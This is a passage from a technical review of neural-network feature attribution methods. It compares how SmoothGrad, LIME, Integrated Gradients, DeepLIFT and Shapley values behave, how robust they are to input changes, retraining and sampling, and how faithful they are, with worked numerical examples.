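The proof for one feature takes a single integration by parts. The normal density p satisfies p′(a) = −(a − x) p(a)/σ², so

E[f′(a)] = ∫ f′(a) p(a) da = −∫ f(a) p′(a) da = (1/σ²) ∫ f(a) (a − x) p(a) da = cov(a, f(a))/σ²

The second step moves the derivative from the network to the density. The analyst chose the density and knows its derivative, so the last integral needs only the network's outputs.

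Whether the least-squares slope matches the average gradient depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose f is a single ReLU, x is 0.5 and the samples are spread evenly between −0.5 and 1.5. The average gradient is 0.75, because three quarters of the samples are positive, but the least-squares slope is about 0.84.

The two methods also agree only if the function has no jumps. If an interface returns 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, the gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so SmoothGrad gives a score of 0. C-LIME with σ = 1 gives about 0.40 at the jump. The surrogate is therefore the better choice for networks that return only labels, and for decision trees, whose outputs also change in jumps.

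The theorem also does not cover LIME as people normally use it. For a ReLU at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, LIME compares the outputs with the feature on and off and gives a score of 1, while C-LIME with σ = 1 gives 0.84. Agarwal and colleagues extend their formula for C-LIME to include a penalty on the squared coefficients by replacing Σ⁻¹ with (Σ + λI)⁻¹, where λ is the size of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. If the noise is independent across features and has equal variance, this penalty shrinks every score by the same proportion and leaves their ranking unchanged. They do not analyse LIME's Lasso penalty.

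### A ReLU near zero

The gradient of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero. Both averaged methods turn this jump into a gradual rise. The gradient is 1 for positive samples and 0 for negative ones, so its average is the probability that a sample is positive. With σ = 1, these are the scores on either side of zero:

| Input | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad and C-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.46 |
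| 0.1 | 1 | 0.54 |

Agarwal and colleagues generalise this with a bound on sensitivity. If the network's gradient never exceeds some maximum length, they prove that the explanation changes by at most

(largest gradient / 2σ) × (distance between the inputs)

For the ReLU, the bound allows a change of 0.1 between the two inputs, and the actual change is 0.08. With σ = 0.1, the scores go from 0.16 to 0.84, so most of the jump returns when the neighbourhood is narrow. The number of features does not appear in the bound.

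The constant in this bound is too small for some functions. The function |x| has a gradient of −1 or 1, so the bound with σ = 1 limits the rate of change of its score to 0.5, but the actual rate at zero is 0.80. The proof treats the integral of the absolute difference between two densities as their total variation distance, which is half that integral. Restoring the factor of 2 gives a bound of the largest gradient divided by σ, which holds in general. Wider noise still makes the explanation more robust.

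### The cost of lacking gradients

The equivalence and the sensitivity bound describe expected scores, which an analyst would reach only with unlimited samples. Agarwal and colleagues also calculate how many samples are enough to come within a distance ε of the expected scores with probability at least 1 − δ. For SmoothGrad with d features, a sufficient number is

n = C × (largest gradient / ε)² × ln(d/δ)

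where C is a constant. For C-LIME, the sufficient number grows in proportion to d ln(d/δ) if everything else stays fixed. Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies ln d by 3 and d ln d by 300.

The difference arises because each gradient contains d slopes, while each query returns one number. A better proof might reduce C-LIME's requirement, but least squares would still need at least d + 1 queries, which is 150,529 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. Grouping pixels into patches, as LIME does, requires fewer queries but gives coarser scores.

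Agarwal and colleagues tested the theory on three small classification problems:

| Dataset | Examples | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated points | 1,000 | 2 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 10,503 | 15 |
| Online shopping | 12,330 | 11 |

Each network had two layers of ten units. On all three datasets, with σ² = 1, the average distance between the SmoothGrad and C-LIME scores fell almost to zero by 100 samples, far fewer than the theory requires.

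Robustness was measured as the largest change in a test input's explanation across ten slightly shifted copies of that input. The changes shrank towards zero as the number of samples grew, so much of the change at small sample sizes must have come from random sampling. SmoothGrad was steadier than C-LIME at equal sample sizes and levelled off at about 200 samples. This comparison favours SmoothGrad somewhat, since each of its samples also needs a backward pass.

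On the bankruptcy data, both methods needed fewer samples to settle when σ was smaller, whereas the theory predicts that very small σ should require more. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that their worst-case analysis explains the mismatch. This seems likely, because a smooth network is almost linear in a small enough neighbourhood, and a least-squares fit with a constant recovers a linear function exactly from d + 1 suitable queries. The scores settled more slowly for a network that stopped training at 86% accuracy than for one that reached 96%.

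These experiments confirm the theorem but do not show that 100 samples would be enough for a large network. The largest dataset had 15 features, and the researchers removed all categorical columns because the theory assumes continuous inputs. The networks also used ELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU.

### Estimating gradients from outputs alone

Stein's lemma also gives a way to estimate gradients without fitting a surrogate. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, add noise z to the input, multiply each output by its noise and average the results:

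estimated gradient = (1/nσ²) Σ f(x + z) z

Its expected value is SmoothGrad's expected score, and it approaches the plain gradient as σ shrinks.

Individual terms can be far from the right answer. For f(x) = x at x = 10, the slope is 1. With σ = 0.1, noise of 0.1 gives an estimate of 101 and noise of −0.1 gives −99. These average to exactly 1, but an estimate from a few independent samples could be far off. Drawing the noise in opposite pairs, known as mirror sampling, cancels most of this error. C-LIME avoids it by fitting a constant term.

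The variance also grows with the number of features, because the estimate for each pixel is disturbed by noise in all the other pixels. Zhang and colleagues reduce it by adding noise to one random rectangular block of the image at a time. They prove that this gives lower variance than adding noise to the whole image if both methods use the same number of noisy copies per pixel. But if a block covers each pixel a tenth of the time, the blockwise method needs ten times as many queries to produce that many copies, so the proof doesn't show an advantage at an equal number of queries. For models that return labels or text, Zhang and colleagues propose explaining a measure of distance between responses, and they demonstrate their method on GPT-Vision.

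Even a perfect estimate of the gradient would share its weaknesses, including zero scores where the output has saturated. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2023) therefore estimates Integrated Gradients instead. Its method, GEEX, picks random points on the line from the baseline to the input, adds noise to each and queries the network. It uses the resulting gradient estimates in place of the true gradients.

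Cai and Wunder state that with enough queries, the scores add up to the change in the network's output. But with noise of a fixed size σ, they add up to the change in a smoothed version of the output. For a ReLU whose input goes from 0 to 1 with σ = 1, the sum is 0.68 instead of 1. The difference disappears as σ shrinks, but then the estimates need more queries.

They compared GEEX with other methods by removing pixels in order of their scores and measuring the average proportional drop in the network's output, so higher numbers are better. All the query-based methods used 5,000 queries per explanation. One of them, RISE, covers random parts of the image and measures how the output changes. In the first three columns, they replaced removed pixels with a baseline, which was zero for the small greyscale images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and a blurred copy of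 the image for ImageNet photographs. In the last column, they used random values instead.

| Method | Access | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet, blurred | ImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 0.884 | 0.840 | 0.378 | 0.856 |
| Estimated gradient | Queries | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 | 0.729 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| GEEX | Queries | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
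| LIME | Queries | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| RISE | Queries | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| Random order | None | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

On the small images, the estimated gradient scores almost the same as SmoothGrad, as we would expect from the theorem. GEEX is slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients, by at most 0.008 in these columns. On ImageNet, where the network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, GEEX falls behind, but Cai and Wunder show that it catches up as the number of queries increases. They also had to blur the noise for ImageNet so that neighbouring pixels changed together. This helps the method find patterns larger than a pixel, but it breaks the estimate's assumption that the noise is independent.

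### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the connection between surrogates and gradients to eight methods. They treat each one as fitting a linear model g to the network f by minimising an expected loss,

E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

where ξ is the random alteration applied to the input x. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in what the linear model has to match:

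| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Normal noise added | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Normal noise added | Gradients |
| Saliency map | Normal noise added, shrinking to zero | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | Whole input multiplied by a number approaching 1 | Gradients |
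| LIME | Features switched off, with LIME's weights | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Change in output |

Gradient methods fit this description because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. The gradient with the smallest average squared distance from a set of gradients is their mean, which SmoothGrad calculates. For Integrated Gradients, the loss uses the gradient with respect to each feature's multiplier, which introduces the multiplication by the input.

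DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP are not among the eight methods. Han and colleagues exclude DeepLIFT because it lacks implementation invariance, whereas the best approximation to a function depends only on the function. The same objection applies to DeepSHAP. Both can still agree with a surrogate on particular networks, but the framework doesn't guarantee it.

Han and colleagues propose choosing methods by whether they recover a model that is already linear. For f(x1, x2) = 2x1 + 3x2 at (5, 0), C-LIME, SmoothGrad and saliency maps return the coefficients, (2, 3). The other five methods return (10, 0) with a zero baseline, so Han and colleagues recommend the first three for continuous data. But (10, 0) is also correct, as a measure of how much each feature added to the output. Dividing each attribution by its feature's value would recover the coefficient wherever that value is not zero.

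Switching features off has a more serious limitation on continuous data, because it tests only two values of each feature. For f(x) = sin(x) at x = π with a baseline of 0, the output is zero at both 0 and π. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion therefore give x a score of zero, even though the function rises to 1 in between and has a slope of −1 at π.

Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns networks that no linear model can match on every input. Let D be the smallest worst-case error any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least D. The proof finds the input where the explanation is most wrong and builds the second neighbourhood from the line joining that input to x.

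The best linear fit to a ReLU on inputs from −1 to 1 is x/2 + 1/4, which is never off by more than 1/4. The line g(x) = x matches the ReLU exactly near x = 1 but is off by 1 at x = −1.

The theorem does not guarantee that the second neighbourhood matters. It may consist of inputs that never occur, and another explanation may do no better there. In practice, the theorem means that "best explanation" has no definite meaning until the analyst specifies which changes the explanation should predict.

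Han and colleagues found that the best-performing attribution methods depended on how the test altered the features. They trained networks to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country and loan repayment from 24 features of an application. They then altered the features that each method scored lowest, which should barely change the output if the scores are right. When they replaced these features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added normally distributed noise instead, SmoothGrad and saliency maps did best.

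Which method does best depends partly on the test. In Cai and Wunder's ImageNet results, SmoothGrad did worse than choosing pixels at random when the removed pixels were replaced with blurred ones, but clearly better when they were replaced with random values.

### What smoothing removes

Averaging gradients reduces the effect of rapid changes in the network's output. For a ripple sin(ωx), averaging over normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the slope by exp(−σ²ω²/2). This leaves 61% of the slope at σω = 1 and 1% at σω = 3.

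This helps when the ripples are errors. For the rippled copy in the previous section, whose slopes were 11 and −9, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.01 gives the original network's slopes of 1 and 1. If two networks' outputs never differ by more than δ, SmoothGrad's expected scores for a feature differ by at most about 0.8δ/σ. But if the ripples belong to the network being explained, SmoothGrad hides part of that network's actual behavior.

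Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, describe this as a loss of faithfulness. They treat a smoothed explanation as the gradient of an implicit surrogate, and define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the surrogate's gradient and the network's, summed over inputs. Because the surrogate is often unavailable, they estimate the gap by comparing the expected frequency of each explanation map with that of the plain gradient. A map's expected frequency is high when its scores change sharply from pixel to pixel.

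SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by about 27% for a convolutional network with ReLUs, 6% for ResNet50 (a deeper image network) and less than 1% for a vision transformer. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT changed it much less than SmoothGrad did on the convolutional network.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained a convolutional network with a smooth replacement for ReLU. Its plain gradient had about half the expected frequency of the ReLU network's, and SmoothGrad made little further difference. The replacement simplifies the maps without altering the explanation afterwards, but it requires training a different network, so it cannot help explain an existing one.

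The gap is a narrow measure of faithfulness. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, even when the network is saturated and the gradient gives every feature a score of zero. The estimate from frequencies is even weaker because it ignores where the scores are, so moving an entire map to the wrong part of the image can leave its expected frequency unchanged.

Tests that remove pixels can favour smoothing, because removing pixels changes the input a lot and the average slope over a neighbourhood can predict the effect better than the slope at one point. In benchmarks from *Playing the Network Backward*, SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies scored 6.06 and 5.19 on two versions of such a test, while the plain gradient scored 6.33 and 5.91 (lower is better). SmoothGrad also roughly halved the largest change in the explanation under small shifts of the input. Someone studying how tiny changes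 could fool the network would still need the sharp local slopes that SmoothGrad averages away.

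## How much attributions move when they should not

### Small changes of the input

One way to measure robustness is to compare how far the attribution moves with how far the input moved. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do this with the local Lipschitz estimate,

L(x) = max ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where A(x) is the attribution at x, ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance, and the maximum is over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x. An estimate of 5 means that some small change of the input moved the attribution five times as far.

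The table compares the small network's attributions at (3, 1.9) and (3, 2.1), the two inputs from the first section. The network's last ReLU switches off between them. The last column gives the ratio for a closer pair, (3, 1.99) and (3, 2.01). DeepLIFT and the Shapley values use a baseline of (0, 0).

| Method | Scores at (3, 1.9) | Scores at (3, 2.1) | Ratio, 0.2 apart | Ratio, 0.02 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
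| Saliency map | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 7.1 | 71 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (0.27, −0.17) | (0, 0) | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Exact Shapley values | (1.05, −0.95) | (1, −1) | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The saliency map's ratio grows without limit as the inputs get closer, because the slopes jump by the same amount no matter how small the step is. DeepLIFT's ratio levels off at about 1.8. The Shapley values hardly move because they depend on the network's outputs, which change smoothly here, rather than on its slopes.

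The argument used earlier for the copied network also applies more generally. If a small change to the input moves none of the outputs used in the calculation by more than 0.2, no Shapley value moves by more than 0.4. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) derive upper bounds of this kind for methods that work by removing features, and show that these attributions become more robust when the network's output changes less steeply with its input.

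In practice, though, surrogate methods did worse than gradient methods. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits and calculated the estimate on 100 test digits for LIME, SHAP, occlusion, saliency maps, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and LRP. Small changes to the input significantly affected all seven, and LIME most of all, which they put down to its explanations being sparse and made of patches. They also tested LIME and SHAP on random forests and a logistic regression, but those results can't be used to compare the two families on neural networks.

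Saliency maps were also unstable. For one photograph of a bull mastiff, a barely visible change moved the probability of the correct class only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but made the saliency map look very different. The same two researchers again found the most drastic changes with LIME and SHAP in a companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). They proposed networks trained to give stable explanations, which did much better on this measure.

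The estimate can exaggerate the difference between the families because it doesn't separate sensitivity to the input from variation due to random sampling. Suppose two LIME runs on the same input typically differ by 0.1. For two inputs 0.02 apart, the ratio would be about 5 even if their expected scores were identical, and it would be larger for closer inputs. In the C-LIME experiments described earlier, most of the movement disappeared as the number of samples grew, which suggests that sampling caused much of it.

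The estimate also depends on the units of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the estimate, and a saliency map's slopes are in different units from LIME's coefficients. On the other hand, when searching for the worst nearby digit, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed most methods 200 evaluations but LIME and SHAP, which are slower, only 40. This favoured LIME and SHAP, because a shorter search is less likely to find the worst case.

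Some changes to the input should not affect attributions, even if they are large. Suppose one network doubles the temperature in Celsius, and another takes the temperature in Kelvin, subtracts 273 and doubles the result. At 20°C both output 40, and both have a slope of 2. But gradient × input gives the temperature a score of 40 in the first network and 586 in the second. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP give the same two scores with a baseline of zero, because zero Kelvin is much colder than zero Celsius. If the second network's baseline is 273 instead, all three give a score of 40 for both networks. Nielsen and colleagues list insensitivity to constant shifts among the requirements for an attribution method.

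### Worst-case changes and curvature

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for small changes to an image that disrupt its attribution as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image network, classified correctly. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see. They tested saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule.

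They compared the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after each change. Moving every pixel value up or down by 8 at random left an overlap of less than 30% for all three methods. The changes they searched for disrupted the scores far more. For a picture of a lorry, they could shift the high scores to a cloud above it while the network still recognised the lorry. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

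The minimum function, x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), shows how an attribution can change completely while the output stays the same. It outputs 1 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01). With a baseline of (0, 0), these are the scores:

| Method | Scores at (1.01, 1) | Scores at (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
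| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Exact Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Averaging gradients along the path from the baseline does not help here. The same feature is the smaller one at every point on each path, so Integrated Gradients assigns it the entire attribution.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, explain such jumps by the curvature of the network's contours. A contour is a set of inputs that all produce the same output, like a line of equal height on a map. The gradient is at right angles to the contour, so where the contour bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient a long way without changing the output. A step of 0.05 along a circular contour turns the gradient by 0.3 degrees if the radius is 10, and by 29 degrees if the radius is 0.1. The minimum function's contour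 has a right-angled corner, where the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

Their bound makes this precise for gradients scaled to length 1:

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ × d(p, q)

Here n is the scaled gradient, p and q are two inputs on the same contour, d is the distance between them along the contour, and λ is the contour's maximum curvature. Two inputs can be close in a straight line but far apart along a winding contour, in which case their explanations can differ more.

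"Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" shows that a photograph can be altered so that its attribution matches that of an unrelated photograph. This worked for six attribution methods, with 100 images for each, on the image network VGG-16, and results on three other networks were comparable. The predicted classes did not change, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

More features make worst-case changes more powerful. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a function g(w · x), a weighted sum followed by one non-linear step. If a small change δ is added to the input, each slope changes by a proportion of about

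(w · δ) × g″ / g′

where g′ and g″ are the first and second derivatives of g. If the squares of the weights add up to 1 and all the weights are equal, changing every feature by ε in the worst direction makes w · δ equal to ε√d for d features. That is 10ε for 100 features and 388ε for the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph.

But this simple function can't explain why the ranking of pixels changes. Its slopes all grow or shrink by the same proportion, so the map stays the same once the scores are scaled to add up to 1, as they were in the experiment. The ranking can change only if different features feed into different non-linear units, as in the minimum function. The image results are still consistent with the argument about dimensions, since the attributions were more robust on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller than ImageNet's.

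Dombrowski and colleagues reduce the curvature by replacing each ReLU with a smooth version when they calculate the explanation:

softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx))

A large β gives nearly the same function as ReLU, and lowering β rounds off the corner. With β = 100, the slopes at −0.1 and 0.1 are 0.00005 and 0.99995. With β = 1, they are 0.475 and 0.525, close to SmoothGrad's scores for the same two points. For a network with a single ReLU, the method is exactly equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular bell-shaped noise distribution. The method needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

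Smoothing recovered the original attributions of the altered photographs. Changes designed to defeat smoothing were much less effective than changes aimed at the unsmoothed methods. Smoothing also made explanations more robust in the 2026 benchmarks described earlier. However, a smoothed attribution explains a slightly different network. At an input of zero, for example, ReLU outputs 0 and softplus with β = 1 outputs 0.69, and such differences can build up over many layers.

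### Running the same method twice

Saliency maps have no random step, and neither do Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a fixed baseline, so only LIME, KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP usually vary between runs. If there are few enough features, KernelSHAP can test every combination of them instead of a random sample, but its scores still change if the analyst draws a new background set.

How much LIME varies depends mostly on how well its surrogate fits. If each feature is on in half of the samples, independently of the others, and all samples have equal weight, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly

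2s / √n

where n is the number of samples and s is the typical difference between the network's output and the surrogate's. With s = 0.14, the standard error is 0.028 for 100 samples and 0.0028 for 10,000. If the network is exactly linear in the on/off features, s is zero and any sample with enough variety gives the same coefficients. This fits an illustration by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, in which LIME and SHAP were stable on a linear classifier but varied between neighbouring inputs on a two-layer neural network.

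Small errors in the coefficients can cause large changes in a list of top features. Suppose two features have true coefficients of 0.10 and 0.09, each estimated with an independent standard error of 0.02. The weaker feature will rank higher in about 36% of runs, and using four times as many samples reduces this only to 24%. If LIME keeps only one of the two, the explanation omits the other, even though the network relies on both almost equally.

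Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several inputs and counted how often it selected each feature. Their models were not neural networks, but LIME uses only a model's outputs, so the sampling works in the same way. They found these results:

| Model | Task | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Simulated data with 8 features | Different runs selected different features |
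| Naive Bayes | Classifying one message about encryption | The same three words every time |
| Random forest | Predicting a defendant's risk rating | Little variation over 50 runs |

The steadiness of a method can therefore vary from input to input. An analyst can check this by repeating the explanation a few times and reporting the spread along with the scores.

More samples reduce random variation but don't correct a badly chosen neighbourhood. In the simulated data, three features determined which of six regions an input belonged to, and a different set of features decided the label within each region. With its default settings, LIME mainly picked up the features that separated the regions, and more samples at the same distance would only have made those estimates more precise. When Zhang and colleagues drew the samples ten times closer to one of the inputs, LIME found the three features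 that mattered there.

DeepSHAP varies when the analyst draws its background set at random. For the small network at (3, 1), x1 scores 1.5 against the baseline (0, 0) and −1 against (4, 0). If each baseline in the background set is equally likely to be either of these, the expected score is 0.25. A score based on N baselines has a standard error of 1.25/√N:

| Baselines | Standard error | Chance of a negative score |
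|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.125 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | Almost none |

These two baselines give unusually different scores, so the results vary more than they would with a more uniform background. The number of baselines needed depends on the network and the input, so the only way to know whether 20 is enough is to draw another 20 and compare the scores.

Checking that the scores add up correctly doesn't detect this kind of error, because they do so for any sample of combinations or baselines.

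A fixed random seed makes scores repeatable and comparisons between two similar inputs fairer, because both use the same combinations or baselines. But if x1's score is negative with one seed and positive with the next, publishing the seed doesn't show which sign is right.

### Training the network again

Retraining a network from different starting values can change its attributions without changing its accuracy, because equally accurate networks can rely on different features. Two networks that each classify 95% of test cases correctly can disagree on up to 10% of them if they get different cases wrong.

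For example, suppose that two columns of a table always hold the same value, with an average of zero. Three networks have learned to output x1, x2 and the average of the two. They are equally accurate, but their attributions at (1, 1) can differ:

| Network | Saliency map | Shapley values, marginal | Shapley values, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| x2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
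| (x1 + x2) / 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Retraining does not change the conditional Shapley values here, while the other attributions depend on which columns each network uses. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if one column stopped working needs those other attributions, but a scientist who wants to know which columns are informative may prefer the conditional Shapley values.

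Lin and colleagues derive bounds on how much attributions can change when the model changes, as well as when the input does. As with the copied network, if retraining barely changes the outputs, including those for altered inputs, exact Shapley values can change only slightly, but plain gradients can still change a lot.

Measuring the effect of retraining requires networks with the same accuracy. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared robustness scores on pairs of image networks, but one network in each pair had been trained for only one or two passes over the data. On CIFAR-10, for example, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. These pairs are useful for testing robustness measures, but differences within a pair may come from the weaker network's incomplete training. The genomics tests described later include a more direct experiment, on overfitted DNA models.

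A retraining test also has to allow for variation between runs of the attribution method. If LIME's scores for two networks differ by 0.03, but two runs on a single network differ by just as much, the scores are no evidence that retraining had any effect. Saliency maps and DeepLIFT with a fixed baseline don't vary between runs, so any difference must come from the networks.

Averaging the attributions from several retrained networks gives steadier scores. For saliency maps, DeepLIFT with a fixed baseline, and exact Shapley values, the average is also the correct attribution for a combined network that averages their outputs. But an analyst who has to explain one particular network's prediction can't use the average, because it doesn't explain any individual network. In the table above, averaging the saliency maps of the first two networks gives (0.5, 0.5), although neither network reads both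 columns.

### Scores that penalise harmless shifts

Many robustness tests count how many of the top-scoring pixels stay the same. In 2024, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that this makes attributions look more fragile than they are. If every high score in a heatmap moves one pixel to the right, the map looks the same to a person, but the overlap between the old and new top-scoring pixels can fall close to zero.

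They therefore also count a pixel as a match if it lies within a few pixels of a top pixel in the other map. On images of digits and clothing, the top pixels from Integrated Gradients overlapped by about 40% after a change designed to disrupt the attributions. Allowing a distance of one pixel raised this to more than 90%. They also tried choosing top pixels that are spread out over the image.

They applied random changes to ImageNet photographs and compared three methods on ResNet50. Some of the networks had ordinary training and others had adversarial training, which includes altered inputs designed to cause mistakes. Higher scores mean that more of the top 1,000 pixels matched:

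| Training | Method | Exact match | Within 3 pixels | Within 3 pixels, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Saliency map | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary | DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary | Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial | Saliency map | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial | DeepLIFT | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

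With ordinary training, saliency maps rank first on exact matches and last when the pixels are spread out. Integrated Gradients has the fewest exact matches here, although it was the hardest of the three methods for Ghorbani and colleagues to disrupt. The order of robustness among these methods depends on the network, the kind of change and the measure.

Part of the improvement in the later columns would appear even with unrelated maps. A distance of 3 pixels in each direction covers a square of 49 pixels, so 1,000 squares can cover much of a photograph. If the top pixels were scattered at random over a 224 by 224 pixel image, about 62% of them would match by chance, compared with 2% for exact matches. Real heatmaps have clusters of high scores, so their chance level will be different, but a score of 0.71 is clearly weaker evidence of similarity than it looks.

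Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare heatmaps from before and after a change. They counted 70% of the answers as agreeing with the more tolerant measure and 30% as agreeing with exact matching, though the 70% included several kinds of answer, such as seeing no difference and preferring the map from after the change. The survey supports the claim that exact matching is too strict, but it does not support any particular distance as the right tolerance.

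Tolerating small shifts also makes sense only when neighbouring features have similar meanings. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but neighbouring columns in a table might be a person's age and postcode, and moving attribution from one to the other changes the explanation completely.

### Is the network or the method at fault?

An abrupt change in an attribution can correctly reflect a change in how the network responds. Ghorbani and colleagues take this view of saliency maps and conclude that the network is fragile and the method works correctly.

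This defence works for an analyst who wants to know the slopes, but not for one who wants to know how much each feature contributed. For the minimum function, the saliency maps at (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) both correctly show which feature limits the output, but they are misleading as a division of credit because both features are necessary at both points. Variation between runs is a clearer case of attributions moving when they should not, because the network and the input are the same each time and the variation comes entirely from the method.

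Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how robust an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a network needs to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise that affects one image but not the next. But someone who wants to learn about the subject, such as which symptoms indicate a disease, needs features that the network uses consistently. For that purpose, they argue, the explanation may have to be more robust than the network.

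Nielsen and colleagues say that attributions should ideally ignore small input changes that leave the network's decision the same, but react to those that change it. A test that looks only at the distance between inputs penalises a method for changing its attributions whether or not the decision changes. Galinkin warns that people can build networks that make either family's explanations misleading, so the fault may also lie with the developer.

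Newer measures therefore take the network's output into account. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanations of tabular data, includes a measure that compares the change in the explanation with the change in the output. Kiourti and colleagues count inputs as similar only if the raw score for the predicted class stays within a set distance of its original value. They then measure the average distance between the attributions.

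They give a good reason for this requirement. In one example, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel caused the network to misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 caused it to misclassify 85%, even though all the copies were close to the original image.

They then ranked attribution methods on each pair of well-trained and badly trained networks. An older measure, based on distance between inputs, ranked the methods differently on the two networks. On CIFAR-10, it put Integrated Gradients last on the well-trained network and fourth on the badly trained one. Their own measure gave the same ranking for both networks on all three datasets, which they take as evidence that it measures the method and not the network.

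The steady ranking has other possible explanations. Their measure uses the distance between raw attribution scores, so a method whose scores are ten times larger looks ten times less robust. If some methods produce larger scores than others, the ranking will be similar for any network. The requirement that outputs be similar was also loose. They let the network's raw score for the predicted class change by up to 5, and a fall of 5 divides the odds of that class by about 148 if the other classes' scores stay the same. As printed, the formula they used to generate similar images rewards a fall in that score until it reaches the limit.

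The comparison also covers only methods that need access to gradients or layers, so it can't show whether LIME and KernelSHAP are less robust than these methods once the outputs are similar. Of the methods covered, SmoothGrad was the second most robust, but its scores correlated least with the effect of removing features. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did better on that test, although their scores moved more.

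## Whether a stable attribution is also a correct one

A robust method can give the same wrong scores every time, so researchers test faithfulness separately. Because nobody knows the true attribution for a large trained network, they randomise the network, plant a cue in its training data, apply the method to a model simple enough to read directly, or delete the top-ranked features and see how the output changes.

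### Randomising the network

If an attribution describes what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the network's weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights one layer at a time, from the output down to the input, and compared the attributions before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training set, then compared the attributions with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

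Saliency maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation's maps stayed almost the same when the weights were random, so they can't help find faults in what a network has learned. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird was still visible on Inception v3 after several blocks of layers had random weights. The absolute values of the scores also kept much of their original order. But with signs included, the rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

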